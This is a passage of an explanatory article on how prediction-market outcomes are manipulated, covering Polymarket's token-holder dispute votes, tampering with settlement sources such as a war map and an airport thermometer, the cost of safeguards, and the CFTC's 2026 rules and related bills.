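Traders again accused large token holders of fixing the result. But a disinterested reader could have ruled either way, because the rules contained two tests that could conflict: what Zelensky wore and what reporters agreed to call it. Unlike in the minerals case, nobody could point to a fact that the vote contradicted. Craig quoted a defender of the voters who said they had a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules. That defence is more convincing for the suit than for the minerals deal.

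Vague wording makes capture harder to prove, because a dishonest voter can claim to have read the contract differently. It also gives power to whoever clarifies the rules. Polymarket can add notes to a contract after trading has begun, and Nechepurenko recorded 1,570 of them. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, but a late note can decide the result.

An $85 million Polymarket contract in 2026 depended on whether the company Strategy would sell any of its Bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy sold some in May, before the deadline, but disclosed the sale only after the deadline had passed. On 1 June Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the vote went to "no". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who argued that the note had forced the voters to ratify a ridiculous ruling. Also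 in June, a $345 million contract on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

### Tampering with a map, a thermometer and a reporter

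A manipulator can also tamper with the source that voters consult. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, to settle contracts on which Ukrainian towns Russia had captured. In November 2025, shortly before a contract on the town of Myrnohrad was due to settle, the map showed a false Russian advance there. The institute acknowledged that someone had made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15 November and said its staff had removed it before the next day's mapping began. Its statement did not establish who made the edit or whether that person had a bet, so the link to the contract rests on the timing.

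The evidence of manipulation is weaker for the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, which Polymarket used to settle contracts on the city's highest temperature each day. The readings jumped suddenly on two evenings in April 2026. Météo-France, the French weather service, suspected interference and filed a complaint with the police. The complaint does not prove that anyone tampered with the instrument, though a real jump in temperature should also have appeared at neighbouring stations.

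A daily maximum is easy to corrupt because a single high reading sets it. If someone warms the sensor by four degrees for ten minutes, the maximum can rise by the full four degrees. Settling on the day's average would cut that to about 0.03 degrees. Polymarket now settles Bitcoin markets on an average, though only over a single minute.

In the third case the settlement source was a person, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*. On 10 March 2026 he reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. A contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day did not count intercepted missiles. People who had bet on "no" pressed him to write that only fragments of an interceptor had landed, and some threatened to kill him. He refused, went to the police and published the messages. Polymarket condemned the threats. His account is good evidence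 that bettors tried to change the record, and they failed because he would not cooperate. A reporter with less support might have changed the wording to avoid the danger.

### What the safeguards cost

A delay is the cheapest protection against a false entry that somebody will soon correct. If the Myrnohrad contract had required the map to show the same thing a day later, the overnight edit would not have mattered. Winners would have been paid later, but at 5% interest, a two-day delay on $10 million costs them about $2,700.

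If a contract settles on several sources, a tamperer has to reach more than one of them to control the result. When the contract takes the middle reading of three weather stations, for example, someone with access to a single thermometer can only shift the result between the other two readings. This works for temperatures because many instruments measure nearly the same thing. But few organisations map the front in Ukraine street by street, and when they disagree about a junction, using two of them causes a dispute that using one would have avoided.

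Precise wording would have prevented the quarrel over the suit. But nobody can foresee every scenario, although Kalshi told Devor that it writes provisions for all of them into its contracts. Precise rules can also produce results that few traders expected, as when Strategy sold its Bitcoin in May and "no" still won.

Bonds discourage careless proposals, but they discourage honest challenges too. A challenger who is right gains $375, half of the proposer's bond, and one who is wrong loses $750. Unless she also has a bet at stake, a challenge is profitable on average only if she is more than two-thirds sure. A larger bond with the same split would leave that threshold unchanged but shut out people with little money. Someone also has to notice a wrong proposal during the two hours allowed for challenges. In July 2025 the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18–1 at baseball, but a $217,000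 contract on the game paid those who had backed the Dodgers. CryptoRank attributes this to a technical fault that nobody challenged in time.

Polymarket has since restricted who may propose answers for many contracts. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) describes a list of 177 approved addresses, chosen for their past accuracy. In the first month, wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. Part of the fall may reflect a change in the kinds of contract that came up, but it is large and makes sense given how many disputes had concerned premature proposals. The list does not prevent corrupt voting, and it removes some of the openness that was the point of using UMA.

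Sports bodies prohibit referees from betting on their own matches, and an exchange could likewise prohibit voters from holding contracts in the disputes they judge. The rule is sound, but UMA's voters are anonymous, so a voter could evade it by betting from a second wallet or through a friend. Enforcing it would require identifying every voter, and an exchange that did that might as well appoint judges.

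Kalshi decides all its own contracts, and a Polymarket spokesperson told Devor that its newer American platform does not use UMA. When an exchange decides its own contracts, customers know whom to complain to or sue, and nobody can buy enough tokens to control the decision. But Fabian's experience suggests that a handful of known people are easier to bribe or threaten than thousands of token holders. The exchange may also be tempted to favour its largest customers.

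Liu and colleagues propose a compromise in which token holders vote first and an independent reviewer looks only at rulings that somebody pays a bond to appeal. The vote would go ahead only if enough tokens backed it to make corruption unprofitable. If the reviewer found an answer plainly false, the voters who had supported it would lose their stakes, which would go towards compensating the traders they had harmed. Under this scheme, the wallet in the minerals dispute would have risked around $2 million, instead of the roughly $2,000 it stood to lose under UMA's 0.1% rule.

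The proposal also pays voters to check the evidence. In simulations based on past disputes, a reward of about $120 was enough for 99% of the contracts that had sufficient backing, assuming that checking the evidence cost a voter $1 on average. But the proposal depends on an honest reviewer, and it does not apply to cases like the suit, because a voter cannot fairly lose their stake for misjudging a question that has no clear answer. The review also would not reverse payments already made.

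Language models could do some of the routine work. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes them as a middle layer that reads a contract's rules, checks the evidence and passes ambiguous cases to people. Such a system would suit the task of checking whether someone has proposed an answer before the deadline, and over half of UMA's votes ended in a ruling of that kind. But a model cannot make a vague rule precise, and one that relied on the altered map of Myrnohrad would have settled the contract as "yes".

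## The United States rules of 2026

Polymarket's offshore exchange can leave disputes to anonymous token holders because it operates outside American regulation. An exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the CFTC as a designated contract market, as futures exchanges do, and registration brings legal duties to prevent manipulation. In 2025 people traded more than $25 billion of contracts on registered prediction markets, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal published in June. By December the agency had approved new rules on which contracts an exchange may list and what the exchange must know about its customers.

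### What an exchange has to certify

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must also enforce its contract terms and monitor trading to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruption of settlement. Trading on secret information falls mainly under the fraud rules that prosecutors are using against Van Dyke.

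The act sets no numerical threshold for "readily", but the fixer's condition suggests a way to judge it. Suppose a pitcher will throw a ball on request for $5,000, the contract on that pitch costs 50 cents, and the fix works seven times in eight. A fixer who can buy 50,000 contracts expects to gain $18,750 before paying the bribe. If the exchange limits him to 5,000 contracts, he expects to gain only $1,875, which is less than the bribe. How easy a contract is to manipulate therefore depends partly on how many the exchange lets one trader buy.

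The exchange makes this judgement itself. Until 2000 it needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract. Now it can certify that the contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day. If the CFTC doubts the certification, it can suspend the contract while it pursues the exchange for false certification or seeks a change in the terms. It can also bring an enforcement case against the exchange.

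In March 2026 the CFTC's market oversight staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges of these duties. It highlighted sports contracts that depend on one or a few people, such as those on injuries, player misconduct or referees' decisions, and encouraged exchanges to consult the leagues before listing them. A staff advisory creates no new law, but an exchange that ignored it would find it harder to claim later that it had no warning.

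### From a flat ban to a case-by-case test

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC a separate power to bar event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. In 2011 the agency banned all contracts in these categories. The law firm Cahill notes that the 2011 rule did not define the categories or specifically require the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

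One dispute began in December 2020, when the exchange ErisX certified contracts on National Football League (NFL) games. ErisX intended them for licensed bookmakers that had taken too many bets on one side and wanted to hedge. The CFTC began a 90-day review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts the day before the deadline. A commissioner later said the staff had drafted an order prohibiting the contracts.

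In 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and the CFTC prohibited them. The agency reasoned that betting on an election was gaming and was illegal in many states. It also warned that the contracts could reward people for spreading false information about a party's chances, and conceded that it was poorly placed to investigate elections. Kalshi challenged the decision, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

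In 2024 the CFTC proposed declaring every contract in the listed categories contrary to the public interest. Under its current chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew that plan in February 2026, proposed a different rule in June and approved that rule on 4 December, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). The rule takes effect on 8 February 2027, according to *CFTC Final Rule Sets Public Interest Test for Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026).

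### When a contract "involves" a war

The new rule first narrows the word "involve". A contract now involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the contract's settlement. In 2023 the CFTC looked at a contract as a whole and also counted other connections to a listed activity. The table applies the plain wording of the new test to some contracts like those in earlier cases.

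| Contract | What settles it | Listed activity |
|---|---|---|
| American forces enter a country this month | A military operation | War |
| A president leaves office this month | Loss of office, for any reason | Probably none |
| Oil costs more than $100 on a given day | A price, even if a war raised it | None |
| A party wins control of the Senate | An election | None |
| A team wins a football match | The match | Gaming |

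The first two rows resemble bets that prosecutors say Van Dyke placed on the same secret. Maduro could have lost power through a resignation or a coup, so a contract on his departure probably does not involve war, even though American forces removed him. If the CFTC banned the contract on the invasion, someone who knew of a raid could still trade the one on the leader. The CFTC could stop that contract only for another reason, for example because it is too easy to manipulate.

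The test also redefines the "unlawful activity" category. In 2023 the agency counted the betting itself as the unlawful activity. Under the new test, the event that settles the contract must be part of the unlawful activity, so a state's ban on election betting no longer brings an election contract into the category.

The June proposal defined gaming as a rule-based activity that people usually take part in for recreation or to entertain others, with measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This definition covers football and roulette but not elections. Almost every sports contract therefore falls into a listed category, and the important question is whether the CFTC will find it contrary to the public interest.

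### Final scores and single plays

The CFTC proposed to weigh how much information a contract's price gives the public, how far the contract threatens market integrity, and whether the exchange can police it. Before 2000 it applied an economic-purpose test, which mainly considered whether a contract helped businesses to hedge or set prices. In its 2023 order it used a form of that test and found that Kalshi's contracts had little hedging value, partly because they settled only every two years and paid all or nothing. Giving weight to information favours prediction markets, since their main claimed benefit is producing forecasts.

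For sport, the agency distinguished results that many people contribute to from events that one person can decide. It considered contracts on pure chance, such as a roulette wheel, likely to be contrary to the public interest. It was also wary of contracts on injuries, officiating and single plays. According to LexBlog, the agency looked favourably in its June proposal on contracts about final scores, points differentials, wins and losses, progress through a tournament, and statistics for a season, a team or an individual player.

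This line would have excluded a contract on Clase's pitches. It would have done less to stop Jontay Porter, who manipulated his own statistics for a game. A player can hold down his points total by himself, as Porter did, even though the total combines many plays. The bookmakers' ban on bets that low-paid players will fall short of a set total addresses this risk better than a general preference for totals.

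Like the bookmakers' limits, the line does not cover the points spread, since banning it would remove much of the business. Gayed cites figures from the final rule showing that about 1.55 million accounts traded roughly $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025, or about $3,900 per account. Contracts that combine several outcomes, the exchanges' version of a parlay, added another $545 million.

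The December rule keeps June's test for "involve" and the June design, with factors in the rule itself and illustrations in an appendix. It differs more from the 2024 plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) describes the change as a move from broad prohibition to a review process.

### Trading while the review runs

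The CFTC reads the statute as allowing a public-interest decision only after an exchange has submitted a contract. The review can take 90 days. The agency may ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but it says the law does not oblige the exchange to agree. If the CFTC finds the contract contrary to the public interest, traders' positions are closed out.

A 90-day review is slow for markets of this kind. Van Dyke bought all his contracts in a week, and Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract would complete 25,920 rounds in 90 days. The first contract might pay out before the CFTC decided, though a ban could still stop an exchange from listing another of the same type.

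The agency has more power over a contract it thinks is easy to manipulate, because it can suspend trading while it challenges the exchange's certification. It could use the listing standard against a contract on an assassination or a raid, which a few people can bring about, without waiting for a public-interest finding. But it would have to act quickly and show that the exchange had certified the contract wrongly.

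In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Reed Shaw (2026) accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Commodity Exchange Act and needlessly weakening the agency with red tape. Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley of Oregon, had asked the CFTC in April to use its existing powers to ban outright contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport.

The CFTC defends its approach by citing the statutory phrase "may determine", which suggests judging particular contracts rather than banning them automatically. It also points out that Congress tied the decision to "the listing" of a contract. This reading is reasonable, and a flat ban would have been open to challenge on that ground. But the agency chose its narrow definition of "involve", which removes some contracts from review entirely.

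### Names behind the trades

On 23 November the CFTC approved a separate rule on the data that exchanges must report. It covers event contracts that are fully collateralised, meaning that both sides pay in advance the most they can lose, like the 75 cents and the 25 cents in the snowfall example. For nine years CFTC staff had used temporary letters to excuse exchanges from the ordinary reporting rules (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*). From 29 January 2027 these exchanges must report much as futures exchanges do and collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

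The main gain could be that regulators can combine one person's accounts across exchanges. Suppose each exchange lets a customer hold 10,000 contracts, and a fixer buys 10,000 on each of three exchanges. No exchange sees anything unusual, but a regulator that can match the three accounts sees one person with 30,000. IBIA pools its members' reports for the same reason. Identity data also make it easier to link several accounts on one exchange, such as Théo's.

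Knowing customers' names helps less when a fixer trades through other people. Clase's friend and his circle could have opened accounts under their real names without any register connecting them to a pitcher. Investigators would still have needed the text messages. The rule also does not identify customers of Polymarket's offshore exchange, where Van Dyke traded.

### What the exchanges check

Kalshi has used its disciplinary powers against customers who traded on events they were involved in. The CFTC's enforcement staff described two of the cases in a February 2026 advisory. In one, a candidate for governor of California bet about $200 on his own race and appeared in an online video of the trade. Kalshi made him give up $246 in profit, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. In the other, an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast bet about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's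 videos. Kalshi made him give up $5,398, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years.

The sums show how much these penalties deter. Someone who expects to gain G if nobody notices, and to give up the gain and pay a penalty P if somebody does, comes out ahead on average if the chance of being caught is below

G / (G + P)

That is 5,398/20,398, or about 26%, for the editor and about 11% for the candidate. An exchange that catches fewer than a tenth of such trades would need larger penalties, although the calculation leaves out the possible loss of a job or reputation. The candidate supplied the evidence himself, so his case is a poor test of Kalshi's ability to find a trader who keeps quiet.

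Kalshi said it had opened about 200 investigations in the previous year. It uses customers' employment details to identify possible conflicts of interest, and in March 2026 it announced that it would block politicians from trading on their own campaigns and athletes from trading on their own sports. Blocking trades beforehand works better than fining people afterward when the exchange has a list of names, as it does for candidates and professional athletes. It has no list of everyone who knows when a technology company will launch a product, so it depends on customers answering truthfully about their jobs.

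In the same month, Polymarket published integrity rules for both its offshore exchange and its American one. The rules forbid trading on stolen secrets or illegal tips, and trading by anyone who can influence the outcome. The last ban would cover a pitcher betting on his own pitch, or an official betting on a decision she is about to make. Polymarket can report suspicious trades to the government, as it did with the Maduro bets, but the ban on people with influence is hard to apply to an anonymous wallet.

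### Agreements with the leagues

Leagues have information that exchanges need, such as who plays, coaches and umpires, and exchanges have the trading records. The National Hockey League signed partnerships with Kalshi and Polymarket in October 2025. In March 2026, MLB named Polymarket its official prediction market exchange and agreed with the CFTC to exchange confidential information about threats to the integrity of baseball.

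These agreements partly reproduce sport's existing arrangement with licensed bookmakers. An exchange can block players on the league's list from trading, and the league can question players after suspicious trades, demand their phones or end their careers. A regulator acting alone would have to build a legal case first.

The partnerships also pay the leagues, which gives them a reason to welcome trading on their games. The information leagues provide still has value, since a league loses more from a scandal than it earns from one sponsor. But Comiskey's silence in 1919 shows that the people who learn of a fix first may profit by saying nothing. The CFTC's direct agreement with MLB is a useful precaution because it does not leave the exchange and the league to decide between themselves what to disclose.

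### Bills in Congress

Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced H.R. 7004, the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, a few days after the Maduro raid. It would forbid federal officials and employees to trade contracts on government action or political outcomes if they have important nonpublic information or could reasonably get it through their work. The second condition matters most because an official's access to secrets is much easier to prove than what was in his mind when he placed a bet. Van Dyke's lawyers, for example, can dispute whether he used a secret.

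Other bills would ban whole groups of contracts or traders. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed banning contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths. He and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, have also proposed barring sports and casino-style contracts from CFTC-registered exchanges. Merkley and Amy Klobuchar want to stop the president, the vice-president and members of Congress from trading any event contracts.

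The CFTC still relied on the categories and discretion that Congress granted it in 2010 when it approved its rule in December, because Schiff's proposed bans had not replaced them. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The sports bill faces the hardest fight because it would close the largest part of the exchanges' business.

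### Who does the policing

Enforcing the rules also depends on staff. The CFTC lost about a fifth of its staff in its 2025 financial year and has several hundred employees to oversee all American futures and swaps. Futures alone have a notional value of some $31 trillion. Exchanges can list thousands of event contracts by sending in certificates. The agency cites the high volume of submissions as a reason for writing clear factors, which it hopes will discourage exchanges from listing doubtful contracts.

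In practice, the exchanges do most of the monitoring, and they earn fees from the customers they are supposed to discipline. An exchange has some reason to be strict, because traders who keep losing to insiders may leave and the CFTC can act against it. It also has a reason to be lenient with a customer who trades millions. The two Kalshi cases are evidence that Kalshi enforces its rules against small traders, but they do not show how it would treat a large one.

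The reporting rule lets the CFTC check an exchange's own investigations against the trades the exchange reported, but agency staff still have to do the checking. The December listing rule saves some work on contracts but doesn't add investigators.

### States and offshore exchanges

State gambling regulators object that the federal approach lets an exchange avoid their licences and rules. If federal law overrides state gambling law on registered exchanges, Kalshi does not have to follow Ohio's ban on bets on individual college players. The June proposal was favourable to contracts of that kind.

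The CFTC replies that Congress gave it exclusive authority over futures in 1974 to end a patchwork of state laws, and extended that authority to swaps in 2010. In 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this argument in a case between Kalshi and New Jersey's gambling regulator. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that in October the CFTC proposed to write its authority over sports, political and cultural contracts into its rules. ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) reports that states, the NFL and others have urged the Supreme Court to review sports contracts.

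The states' legal case depends on whether Congress meant to take sports betting regulation away from them when it extended federal authority over swaps. Their practical objection is easier to accept, because state regulators have experience with match fixing that the CFTC lacks, and a uniform national rule protects bettors only if it is at least as strict as the rules it replaces. The CFTC could partly address this objection by adopting restrictions that bookmakers already apply, such as the one on bets involving low-paid players.

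Strict national rules may also push traders to offshore markets, and a ban at home would not have stopped Van Dyke, who already traded offshore. It might have reduced his winnings if fewer ordinary traders had bet against him, but offshore markets already attract many traders from outside the United States. The CFTC's rules will therefore be most effective against corrupt traders who need an American account. Prosecutors will have to pursue the others through banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, as they did with Van Dyke.

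### What broad bans would cost

Exchanges and trading firms worry instead that regulators will destroy useful forecasts. The trading firm Susquehanna urged the CFTC to avoid blanket prohibitions. The June proposal cites work by Diercks, Katz and Wright, published by the Federal Reserve, which found that Kalshi's prices quickly reflect new information and may represent the range of plausible economic outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. That finding supports contracts on inflation and interest rates, but it is not evidence on whether a contract on tonight's air strike is worth having.

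The senators' list would have removed the election markets whose forecasts did better than the polls in 2024. A narrower rule against contracts whose outcomes a few people can decide would eliminate fewer useful forecasts, and it would cover most of the corrupt or suspicious trading in the soldier's and pitchers' cases.

But that rule cannot depend only on the number of people involved. Twelve people vote on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and contracts on those decisions are among the most useful that an exchange lists. The voters are publicly known, face strict limits on what they may trade and say, and would risk their careers by leaking. The dozens of soldiers and officials who know about a secret raid are harder to identify, and the public learns who they were only afterwards, if at all. A regulator deciding which contracts are too dangerous has to consider who controls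 the outcome and whether anyone can watch them.
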